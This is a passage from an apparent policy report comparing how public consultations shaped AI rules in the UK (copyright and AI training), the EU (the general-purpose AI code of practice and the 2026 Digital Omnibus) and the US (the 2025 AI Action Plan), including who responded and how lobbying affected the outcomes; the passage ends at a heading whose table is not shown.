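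The December statement describes each sector's preferences without giving percentages. Most creative respondents strongly opposed option 3 and wanted licences in all cases, while most technology respondents favoured option 2 or 3. Only about 350 online respondents supported either of these two options. If more than half of the technology respondents online were among them, the sector sent at most about 700 online responses, or 7% of the online total.

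Technology companies also disagreed about the compromise, so the government's preferred option had few enthusiastic defenders even among the companies it was meant to attract. Google supported a modified opt-out, and techUK, the industry's trade association, said that some members saw option 3 as the minimum needed to compete. OpenAI and Anthropic preferred option 2. OpenAI feared that under an opt-out, lawyers would have to check before every new training run which owners had withdrawn their works. Small creators also found an opt-out impractical, complaining that they could never keep track of every copy of their work.

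### The government's retreat

In January 2025, before the consultation had closed, the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected second chamber, amended a government data bill to make AI companies disclose the copyright works they used. The elected House of Commons removed the provision, the Lords repeated the demand several times, and the dispute lasted until June. According to Wiggin's *AI and copyright government publishes progress statement following consultation*, the two Houses settled on requiring the government to publish a report and an economic impact assessment by 18 March 2026. The settlement did not require AI companies to disclose the works they used.

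About 80 officials read the replies without AI, though the government was developing a tool called Consult to do this. The December 2025 statement left all four options open, which the trade publication Complete Music Update (2025) interpreted as an attempt to avoid offending either side. CLA, which licenses the copying of published works, called the results "overwhelming support for a licensing-based approach".

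In March 2026 the UK government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward. It cited strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in the industry and in other countries' laws. The government's required impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), accompanied the announcement and also identifies areas where the government needs more evidence.

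| What many creators wanted | Decision in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| No broad exception for AI training | Opt-out no longer preferred, though a narrower exception remains possible |
| A legal duty to disclose training data | Voluntary good practice first, with legislation possible later |
| UK copyright rules for models trained abroad | No change for now |
| No copyright in works made entirely by AI | Agreed in principle |

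This is unusually good evidence of uptake. The government stated a preference before it consulted, then withdrew it, moving closer to what most respondents wanted, and cited their views as a reason. But it did not adopt the option that 81% had chosen. It left the law on training unchanged for now, which was option 0, so creators also lost the openness measures that would have come with option 3. Simmons & Simmons, another law firm, titled its commentary *A masterclass in can-kicking*, which reflects how the decision looked to people who had expected a policy.

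### Why the outcomes differed

The copyright consultation drew 28 times as many written replies as the white paper. It also involved richer and better organised interests, a fight in Parliament and far more newspaper coverage. Because these differences occurred together, comparing the two consultations cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The order of events and the failed plan of 2022 can narrow the possibilities.

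Labour was in office throughout the retreat on copyright, so a change of governing party cannot explain it. Liz Kendall's replacement of Peter Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025 is a more plausible explanation, although newspapers had reported that May that Kyle no longer preferred the opt-out. The prime minister did not change until July 2026, after the decision. The 2024 election may have delayed the binding requirements, but it does little to explain the two further years without a bill, because Labour had also promised them.

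Creators did not need 11,520 replies to win, since they had defeated the 2022 plan after a consultation that drew fewer than 100. Opposing a policy in large numbers does not reliably work elsewhere either. In 2003, US regulators relaxed their limits on media ownership even though almost everyone who commented opposed the change. The number of replies may still have helped creators by making it embarrassing for ministers to describe their option as a compromise.

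Olson's theory explains why so many people replied about copyright. Record companies, publishers and picture libraries stood to lose licence fees, and they already had associations that could draft letters for individual artists to sign. Hardly anyone could expect a comparable payment from safer AI models. But it does not explain who won, because AI developers also had a concentrated stake in copyright. Disagreement among the developers over the opt-out probably weakened them.

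Support in the Lords was not enough by itself either. In May 2024 the Lords passed the Conservative peer Lord Holmes's bill to create an AI authority, but it had no government backing and lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. On copyright, by contrast, peers could delay a bill that ministers needed. This leverage may well have mattered, but its effect cannot be separated from that of press attention, because the first Lords vote, the newspaper campaign and the end of the consultation all came within a month. Newspapers were also copyright owners with money at stake, so their coverage was partly lobbying.

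The most important difference may be that creators were mostly defending existing copyright law, whereas people who wanted duties on AI developers needed Parliament to pass a new law. The creators' results support this explanation. They had the same replies, money, peers and newspapers behind both of their demands, but they stopped the copyright exception and failed to get a law on disclosure. Technology companies' opposition to strict disclosure rules may also have contributed to that failure. Still, by March 2026 neither consultation had produced a new legal duty for AI developers, though one had drawn a few hundred replies and the other more than 11,000.

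## The European Union, 2024 to 2026: the code of practice and the amended AI Act

While British governments were promising duties for the developers of the most capable AI models, the EU had already put some into law. The AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it left a code of practice to settle which risks to test for and who should do the testing. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse must show this in some other way.

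The code went through three published drafts before the final version of July 2025. That year, the Commission also proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which legislators had agreed on only in 2024.

### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, ran the process. On 30 July 2024 it opened a public consultation aimed at developers, other businesses, civil society, rights holders and academics (European Commission, *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). It also appointed 13 independent experts to write the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. As chairs and vice-chairs, the experts led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment,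 technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Only people who had registered by 25 August could take part. After that meeting, participants could comment on each draft in writing and at working group meetings. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

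The comment rounds were short. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft of November 2024 and sent 354 replies. The second draft came out on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January, and drew 336 replies. Participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft in March 2025. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May for the final code, which appeared ten weeks late, on 10 July.

### Who replied

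The opening consultation received 427 submissions. CEPIC (2024), an association of picture agencies that took part, reported the breakdown the AI Office presented at the first meeting.

| Group | Share of submissions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 32% | 137 |
| Rights holders | 25% | 107 |
| Civil society | 16% | 68 |
| Academia | 13% | 56 |
| Others | 14% | 60 |

The business share rises from 32% to 57% if all rights holders are counted as business. Many of them are publishers, record companies or their associations, but the combined figure would group them with developers, their opponents in the dispute over training data. Rights holders also outnumbered civil society by about three to two. This fits Olson's theory, because a publisher has more to gain from a copyright clause than a member of the public has from a clause on risk assessment.

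These groups gave mostly similar answers to the consultation's closed questions. CEPIC reports that about 90% of respondents supported proper data management and designing models to be reliable, fair and secure. Such general aims were easy to support, as they had been in the 2020 white paper questionnaire. Disagreements appeared once the chairs had to specify what companies must do.

### Which risks developers must assess

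The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. The entry on manipulation included disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed only four risks. The chairs made automated research part of loss of control and narrowed manipulation to the targeted distortion of people's behaviour. They moved discrimination to a second list, together with risks to privacy, freedom of expression and the environment. Developers would have to assess a risk on the second list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model,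 meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, describes confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments. Both companies asked, in identical words, for the code to make assessing the risk of discrimination optional. The investigation concludes that they coordinated their positions, though both could also have copied the wording from a trade association.

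Civil society groups wanted the opposite. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, pointed out that the Act itself gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of risks from these models. It argued that the chairs had read the Act too narrowly by requiring a direct causal link between a model's most advanced capabilities and the harm. Fortune (2025) reported that several legislators who had negotiated the Act were also worried, and blamed lobbying by US companies and pressure from the Trump administration. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" in their letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.

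In a note published with the third draft, the chairs had said that the risks they removed were serious, but that other parts of the Act and other laws, such as data protection law, dealt with them better. This argument is reasonable in some cases. If a company uses a model to screen job applicants, the Act's rules for high-risk systems already cover the recruitment tool. The argument is weaker for a bias that a model carries into thousands of products, many of which are not high-risk. The British government had made a similar point in 2024, when it argued that regulating each use separately left a gap.

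The final code kept the four risks, which clearly matched what Google and Microsoft wanted. It also required developers to follow a structured process to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so civil society recovered a little of what it had lost. The companies' papers make it plausible that they influenced the code, but the chairs also wanted a legal definition that would hold up, and may have reached the same reading of the Act without those papers.

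### Testing, copyright and publication

The table follows five disputed points through the drafts.

| Point | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale discrimination | Always | Only under certain conditions | Only under certain conditions |
| Testing by outside experts before release | "Sufficient" testing | Required for each systemic risk, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |
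| Checking data obtained from others | Reasonable copyright checks before signing a contract | Reasonable efforts to find out how the data was collected | No separate duty |
| Handling complaints from rights holders | Encouraged | Required | Required |
| Publishing safety plans and model reports | Required, with redactions | Only where needed to assess or reduce risks | Summaries, only where needed |

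Neither side clearly won on outside testing. The first draft called for "sufficient" independent testing before release without defining the word. By the third draft, independent assessors had to examine every systemic risk the developer had identified, unless the model was at least as safe as one already on the market. Some participants, whom the chairs did not name, had worried that there were too few competent assessors and that some might not protect trade secrets. The chairs gave developers until November 2025 to find assessors and let them reject any who would not agree to confidentiality. A developer that could not find a qualified assessor could still release its model, but had to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk was acceptable.

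These exceptions could exempt many models from testing. But the third draft was harder for a company to ignore than the first, because the company had to show that an exception applied. The chairs also added protection from legal retaliation for independent researchers who test models after release and follow certain rules. Safety organisations had wanted compulsory outside testing, and they got it for the models most likely to bring new dangers.

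Developers objected strongly to having to check whether datasets from other companies complied with copyright law. Google and Microsoft said in their papers that this would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft of the code replaced the checks with a weaker duty to seek information about how others had collected the data, and the final code dropped that duty too. The third draft had six copyright measures, while EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts five in the final code.

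Companies that run search engines also gained. The first draft required them to make sure that websites which blocked their AI crawlers did not become harder to find in search results. By the third draft, the chairs only "encouraged" companies to do this. Google is the obvious beneficiary, since websites that depend on its search engine may be afraid to block its crawlers.

However, rights holders won a requirement that developers name a contact person and accept complaints, which the first draft had only encouraged. Corporate Europe Observatory leaves this out and overstates one of the losses. It reports that a ban on "copyright infringing uses of the model" became a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output. The third draft contained both, since developers still had to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service, except for open-source models. The final code also replaced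 "reasonable efforts" with a duty to put technical safeguards in place.

The code's provisions on publishing safety plans and reports steadily weakened during drafting. The chairs acknowledged that publishing these documents was already common practice in the industry, but in the third draft they made it conditional "to better align with the AI Act". The companies had a point when they complained that the publication provisions went beyond the law, because the Act requires developers to give information to regulators and business customers but does not require them to publish their risk assessments. The same complaint was weaker on discrimination, which the Act mentions.

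### What the chairs said about the comments

Notes in the third draft explain what the chairs changed and often why, which is more explanation than most governments gave in the earlier consultations. The notes also show that not every change was a concession to industry. For example, the chairs lengthened the time developers must keep records of serious incidents from 12 to 36 months, because respondents had found 12 months too short. They also added protection against retaliation for workers at companies too small for the EU's whistleblowing directive to cover.

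Other changes made the code lighter. In the first draft, developers had to reassess a model's risks at least every six months. The chairs replaced this with a duty to do so when something important had changed. They also removed a regular assessment of whether developers were following their own safety plans, after "many stakeholders, in particular providers" complained about paperwork. ("Providers" is the Act's word for companies that supply models.)

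That note is unusual in naming the group behind a request. Most notes refer only to "stakeholders" or "feedback", and the AI Office did not publish the individual comments on the drafts. Readers can therefore see that comments led to a change, but not whether they came from a company, a university or a campaign group, even though the process divided participants into groups from the start.

### Complaints about access

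Corporate Europe Observatory's main complaint was that developers had much better access to the chairs than anyone else. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the reported list for the workshops. The other 350 or so organisations were limited to crowded online meetings in which they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and officials normally took the ten most popular. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to a participant from the free-speech group Article 19, officials said only minor changes were still possible.

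The writers' associations had similar complaints. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The council's secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, never received the full list of participants she had asked for, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Klüver's research on EU lobbying suggests that not having the list may have mattered, because groups succeed as part of coalitions.

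The European Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code was addressed mainly to developers, who should be able to discuss it directly with the chairs. This is a good reason to consult developers about technical details, since nobody else knows how they train and test their models, but it does not justify keeping what they said from the other participants. Although the Commission had promised transparency about these discussions, Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that the other participants never received the minutes.

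The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office organise the process and, according to insiders, summarised written comments for the chairs. One of them, Wavestone, had won an award as a Microsoft partner. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. A public management expert they consulted said that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. The campaigners' investigation does not show that the consultants distorted any summary, but the Commission should have been able to explain how it had checked.

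Companies also felt badly treated. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Developers made up less than a tenth of the organisations involved, but the chairs did not decide by vote. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and said it would not sign without major changes. Euronews reported in April that the US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code. Virkkunen had already tried to reassure companies in February, promising that the code would not create "any extra burden".

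*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave a few leading US companies further privileged access in the last weeks before the code was published. On the five points in the table, the final code doesn't show large concessions from this period, except that it dropped the duty to check other companies' data. Most of the changes industry wanted were already in the third draft.

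### The power to refuse

Developers had an advantage that respondents to an ordinary consultation lack, because the code would have been almost useless if enough developers had refused to sign it. The chairs therefore had to write something they would accept. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the developers' signatures the code would be "a joke". Campaign groups could also walk out, as Reporters Without Borders did, but the code could go ahead without them.

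This advantage was limited because the underlying duties were compulsory. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, explains that the Commission can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones. Companies that refuse to sign therefore face more uncertainty and probably more questions from the AI Office. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up* (2025) shows that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had signed by August 2025, when the Commission released the names. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, even though the chairs had met several of the industry's demands.

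*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also concludes that industry significantly shaped the code, and notes that the Act's provisions on general-purpose models were vague because legislators had added them late. Similarly, Yackee found that US agencies writing rules responded more to interest groups when Congress had given them less clear instructions. If the Act had listed the systemic risks, Google and Microsoft would have had to persuade Parliament and 27 governments, rather than 13 experts, to remove discrimination from the list.

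### The case for postponing the high-risk duties

The Act's duties for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies planned to comply by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies were late in producing them, and businesses started to ask for a delay. In June 2025 the Polish government suggested a "stop the clock" law. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists this proposal alongside criticism of European regulation from the US vice-president, JD Vance. The Commission refused at first, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that it was still ruling out a delay for the time being when the code came out in July.

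Two months later, from 16 September to 14 October 2025, the Commission asked for evidence on a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify several digital laws. Euronews noted that the Commission would also draw on 718 replies to three earlier calls about data, cybersecurity and the use of AI. The Commission published its proposals on 19 November, 36 days after the deadline. Colombia had taken only six days, but 36 was still hardly enough to prepare the amendments from scratch, so officials must have started drafting before they had all the replies.

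Related consultations suggest that business was the largest group of respondents. IDPC reports that industry sent 47.2% of the nearly 400 replies to a consultation on the Act's definition of AI and its list of banned practices, while citizens sent 5.74%. The Commission opened a "fitness check" of digital law on the day it published the omnibus and received just under 200 replies. According to IAPP (2026), industry sent more than 60% of them and often repeated what it had said about the omnibus.

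The organisations that responded to the call and the later proposal divided along familiar lines.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Position |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITALEUROPE | Technology industry | Postpone the high-risk duties |
| ACT \| The App Association | App developers | Simplify the rules, especially for small firms |
| KIBV | German AI companies | Supported several of the amendments |
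| ANEC | Consumers in standard-setting | Opposed postponing the Act |
| BEUC | National consumer organisations | Keep consumer protections |
| EDRi | Digital rights groups | Opposed weakening the rules |
| Liberties | Civil liberties groups | Warned that the omnibus threatened fundamental rights |

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argued for delay because companies could not realistically comply while standards and official guidance were missing and several countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. ACT | The App Association's *Response to the EC consultation on the Digital Omnibus* stressed that the cost of so many digital laws falls disproportionately on small firms.

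ANEC (2025) replied to the call in order to argue that late standards did not justify postponing the Act. EDRi (2025), which has over sixty member groups, and Liberties, in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Paper*, raised concerns about the whole package, which also affected data protection. After the Commission published its proposal, BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set out the consumer organisations' objections.

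The missing standards were a real problem. EPRS (2026) reports that the Commission's consultations identified the same bottlenecks as DIGITALEUROPE, including delays in naming the authorities and inspection bodies. But the Commission had alternatives to postponing the duties. The Act allowed it to write its own specifications if standards were late, and it could have published its guidance sooner. Industry's argument was therefore better evidence that companies needed something to follow than that they needed another 16 months.

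Two comparisons claim that the proposal closely matches what business wanted. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's text with the positions of large technology companies and argues that the companies shaped it. KIBV (2026) welcomed several amendments that it said "directly respond" to its requests. The two organisations want opposite policies, but both have a reason to exaggerate industry's influence, LobbyControl to warn the public and KIBV to impress its members. The Polish government had also asked for a delay, so the match alone cannot show which request mattered.

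### What Parliament and the Council changed

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties apply some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on a final date if that came first. Parliament and the Council replaced this flexible start with fixed dates.

| Subject | Original Act | Proposal, November 2025 | Amended Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | From 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
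| Duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Registering systems that companies consider exempt | Required | Dropped | Required |
| AI "nudification" apps | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

Companies now knew when they had to comply, but the fixed dates were also the latest ones the Commission had proposed. People whom a high-risk system might harm lost the chance that protection would start earlier if the standards were ready in time. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, six days before the first duties would have started. With so little time left, opposing the delay meant risking that the duties would take effect without the standards.

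KIBV had welcomed the Commission's plan to stop requiring companies to register systems they judge exempt from the high-risk duties. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement, so outsiders can still see in a public database which companies have exempted themselves. They also rejected the flexible start date, another of the four proposals for which KIBV had claimed some credit. A study that compared industry's requests only with the Commission's proposal would have counted both changes as successes for industry.

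The delay also weakened the chairs' argument about discrimination. In March 2025 they had moved discrimination off the main list, against civil society's wishes, partly because the Act's rules for AI systems would deal with it. The rules for recruitment and credit scoring were then due to apply in August 2026, but the omnibus gave companies until December 2027. Equality and data protection law still applied in the meantime.

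### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. In the first draft of the code, the chairs asked how the list of systemic risks should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. In the third draft they put both on the second list, with discrimination. Civil society organisations protested to Virkkunen that this made measures against such material voluntary. The chairs did not move it to the main list in the final code, and the Commission's omnibus proposal of November 2025 contained no ban on nudification apps.

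Within weeks, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were producing large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children and posting them on X. The scandal led to investigations in several countries, and Parliament and the Council each added a ban to their versions of the omnibus. The ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies that offer general image generators can avoid the ban if they take effective measures to prevent this use.

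Civil society had asked for stronger rules before the scandal, so the ban partly matches its requests. But legislators had those requests in 2025 and did not act on them, much as the Australian government had proposals for regulating frontier developers before the Medicare breach. The omnibus also helped because Parliament and the Council were already amending the AI Act, with a deadline of 2 August, so supporters of the ban did not have to wait for the Commission to propose a new law.

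## The United States, 2025: the AI Action Plan

In the spring of 2025, the US government was collecting advice on its own AI policy while objecting to the EU's code of practice. President Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI on 20 January, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed an order giving his advisers 180 days to write an "AI Action Plan". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, asked the public what the plan should contain. The government later published 10,068 of the replies.

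Individuals sent most of these replies and wrote mainly about copyright, which the plan of 23 July does not mention. The plan includes many of the technology companies' requests, but this overlap may overstate their influence, because Trump had set the plan's direction before anyone commented and companies had mostly asked for things that suited it.

### What the government asked

In *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order's title, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", already expressed a view on regulation. Its one-sentence policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, the economy and national security.

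NITRD, the federal office that ran the consultation for OSTP, repeated these aims when it asked for ideas to sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies. People who wanted stricter rules could ask for them only in response to this request for ways to avoid burdensome ones. According to Mondaq (2025), comments could cover any AI topic, and OSTP suggested data centres, chips, open-source development and government purchasing, among others.

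The comment period ran from 6 February to 15 March 2025, and the plan came out 130 days after it closed. Officials had much longer to consider the replies than Colombia's ministry took in 2024. But this was a request for information, so OSTP did not have to answer any of them, and it published no draft of the plan.

Before publishing the comments, NITRD removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. If it treated identical letters from different people as duplicates, the published total leaves out part of any mass-comment campaign.

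### Who commented

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used AI software to sort the comments. Its report *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 9,313 from individuals, or 93%. About 95% of these concerned AI and copyright, often AI's effects on artists. That is roughly 8,850 comments, or seven in every eight that the government published.

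Around 40% of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. IFP describes more than 90% of their comments as extremely short, negative and "non-substantive". "Non-substantive" is a little harsh, because a one-line demand that AI companies pay for the work they copy is still a policy request, though it gives an official very little detail to act on.

Individuals had raised similar worries two years earlier. Imbue, an AI company, analysed their comments in NTIA's 2023 consultation on AI accountability and found them overwhelmingly negative. Job loss and copyright came up much more often than discrimination or AI systems that nobody can control. This fits Olson's theory, because job loss and copyright affect people's own incomes.

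The other 755 comments came from organisations, more than four times as many as NTIA received from organisations in 2023. IFP analysed the 721 that seemed most likely to contain policy ideas and extracted 4,784 recommendations, an average of between six and seven per organisation. It found moderate differences in what each type of organisation stressed.

| Type of organisation | Subjects it stressed |
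|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | Global engagement, infrastructure, deregulation |
| Other AI companies | Government purchasing, effects on markets |
| Industry associations | Infrastructure, deregulation |
| Think tanks | Security, export controls |
| Academia | Basic science, infrastructure |
| Advocacy organisations | Ethics, civil rights, data, intellectual property |
| Professional societies | Standards, regulation, healthcare |

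Infrastructure was among the most popular subjects overall, with 1,129 recommendations, or 24% of the total. There were 721 recommendations on security, 662 on education and skilled workers, 605 on evidence about the risks of AI, 194 on export controls, and 156 on open-source AI. A recommendation could count under more than one subject.

Counting recommendations gives more weight to organisations that send long lists. A trade association with 20 requests counts 20 times as much as a charity with one thoroughly argued request. The totals are therefore a better guide to what officials had to read than to what most organisations wanted.

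Requests about risk were often demanding. Some organisations wanted the government to require tests by developers or outside auditors, and others wanted a system for reporting incidents. IFP found that frontier developers tended to avoid the subject. Anthropic was an exception, as the next study also found.

### Six worldviews

For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions, mostly from companies and trade associations. They also used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to classify all 10,068 comments.

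The model identified the sender of each comment and assigned them to one of three groups: Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society. It then assigned the comment up to two of six "worldviews" and gave reasons for its choices. It discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. The researchers corrected a few errors by hand, such as a Microsoft engineer's personal opinion that the model had counted as Microsoft's.

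The table gives the six worldviews, with examples from the submissions that the researchers read.

| Worldview | Main concern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, growth and fewer rules | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Microsoft, IBM, Workday |
| Open AI innovator | Open-source models and shared data | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare |
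| Safety advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks | Anthropic, Intel |
| Public interest AI | Rights, equity and public welfare | Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic |

Companies generally wanted American leadership, light regulation and one national standard in place of differing state laws, but they disagreed about much else. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation, and True Ventures called compulsory impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". IBM supported assessments as long as they were voluntary. Anthropic argued that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them.

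The Leadership Conference, a civil rights group, asked for legally enforceable audits for bias, and EFF, a digital rights group, asked for public notice and comment before government agencies buy AI tools. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination. Carvão and colleagues write that industry asks whether AI can be built safely, while civil society asks who it would be safe for.

The reading of individual submissions is the more reliable half of the study, but some of the labels fit badly. Intel is labeled a safety advocate because it recommended security features built into chips, which have little to do with the catastrophic risks in the paper's definition.

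The instructions for the language model have more serious problems. They list "maintain global dominance" as a typical phrase of accelerationists, but a later rule assigns comments about American leadership in international competition to national security hawks. They also list "containment" as a sign of both safety advocates and hawks. Because the government had asked how to sustain American dominance, the model could classify respondents who simply used the government's wording as hawks, whatever else they believed.

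The researchers compared Gemini's labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The labels matched for about 85% of worldviews and 99% of sender types. This shows that the models were consistent, but both could have made the same mistakes. Nearly all comments came from one type of sender, so even labels assigned at random in the proportions of the final results would have matched on sender type about 95% of the time.

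### A civil society that includes JPMorgan Chase

After the corrections, the study had 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society. The Civil Society group is so large because the researchers defined it broadly. They told the model to include individuals, non-profits, academics, the media, think tanks, governments and every trade association, "regardless of the industry they represent". They also included large companies outside the technology industry, such as JPMorgan Chase, Boeing and PepsiCo.

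IFP's figures imply that the Civil Society group contains 8,828 individuals (95%) and 490 organisations, assuming that all 485 discarded comments came from individuals and that nobody in the two technology groups was writing as an individual. If some of the discarded comments came from organisations, the share of individuals is higher.

The 490 organisations include universities, public bodies, banks and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Non-profit groups acting for a cause or a section of the public must therefore make up a small part of the 9,318. That total is 35 times the technology industry's, but the ratio is a poor measure of civil society's strength. Technology companies alone sent about a third of the comments from organisations.

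This also affects the results by worldview. Most individuals wrote about copyright, and the model was instructed to prefer "Public Interest AI" for comments about rights, consent or creative access. If that worldview had a large share of Civil Society comments, it would therefore reflect artists' objections to AI training more than the views of charities and campaign groups.

In their text, Carvão and colleagues contrast industry with civil society mostly by using submissions from groups such as EFF, and they discuss trade associations separately. This makes the contrast much sounder than the group totals. But they also call the comments a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", which cannot be right, because people chose whether to write and nobody would expect seven out of eight Americans to name copyright as their main concern about AI.

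### Comparing the comments with the plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan is advisory, but Trump signed three binding orders on the same day to carry out parts of it.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with the comments from the 755 organisations and sorted its contents into three kinds.

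| Popular requests that the plan reflects | Popular requests missing from the plan | Measures that few had asked for, or that went further than the comments |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Guidance on copyright | Action against "woke AI" |
| Energy and data centres | A national privacy law | A review of past Federal Trade Commission cases |
| Cooperation between government and industry | Safeguards for high-risk uses | Stronger measures on chip manufacturing and export controls |

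The third column is the most questionable. IAPP also lists the plan's measures against state AI laws in this column, as an idea from the administration. But in IAPP's own early review of the comments, companies and trade groups had asked for federal legislation to be passed before the states created a patchwork of rules. Only the plan's method was new, which was to tell agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding certain federal funds and to limit the funding if those laws might make it less effective.

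Export controls were also a common request. IFP found 194 recommendations on the subject, most of them for stronger or more effective controls, and American Action Forum, a think tank, listed export controls among the five main themes of the comments.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that had itself responded to the consultation, found that the plan contained many ideas from prominent respondents, including support for open models, faster permits, security for AI laboratories and research on interpretability (how AI models work internally). CSET considered immigration the plan's most notable omission. Google and many other respondents had said that the country needed skilled foreign workers to keep its lead, but the subject divided Trump's supporters.

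Critics of the plan disagreed about whether the White House had listened to anyone besides industry. More than 90 organisations published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the White House released its own. The leaders of the AI Now Institute, which helped to organise the rival plan, said that "Big Tech interests" had written the official one. A policy lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge called the official plan a handout to powerful companies, but acknowledged in *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* that some experts' comments had reached the White House, particularly on testing and interpretability.

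### Topics in the letters and the plan

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to make a more systematic comparison. They cleaned the text of the submissions and applied topic modelling, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur together. For example, letters that often use "artist", "stolen" and "copyright" would produce one topic, and letters that often use "grid", "power" and "permit" would produce another. The researchers also counted how often each type of respondent discussed the main topics, and compared the results with the plan.

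Researchers found that individuals were most concerned with how AI affects people's lives, while other respondents wrote more about developing AI. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policies and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

The finding about individuals is convincing with little need for software, because about 95% of them wrote about copyright and the plan does not mention it. The finding about the private sector is weaker evidence, because topic counts, like Lake's keyword profiles, do not capture the positions people took. For example, Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted export controls loosened in some way, while the White House proposed to enforce them more strictly.

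Similar language in company letters and the plan may mean that companies copied the government. Trump's order set dominance, competitiveness and national security as the goals, the consultation repeated them, and companies with professional lobbyists wrote their letters to match. Individuals who wrote to complain that their drawings had been stolen had less reason to mention competition with China.

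### Eight requests

The table below follows eight requests and adds the January order, which is the closest thing to a draft.

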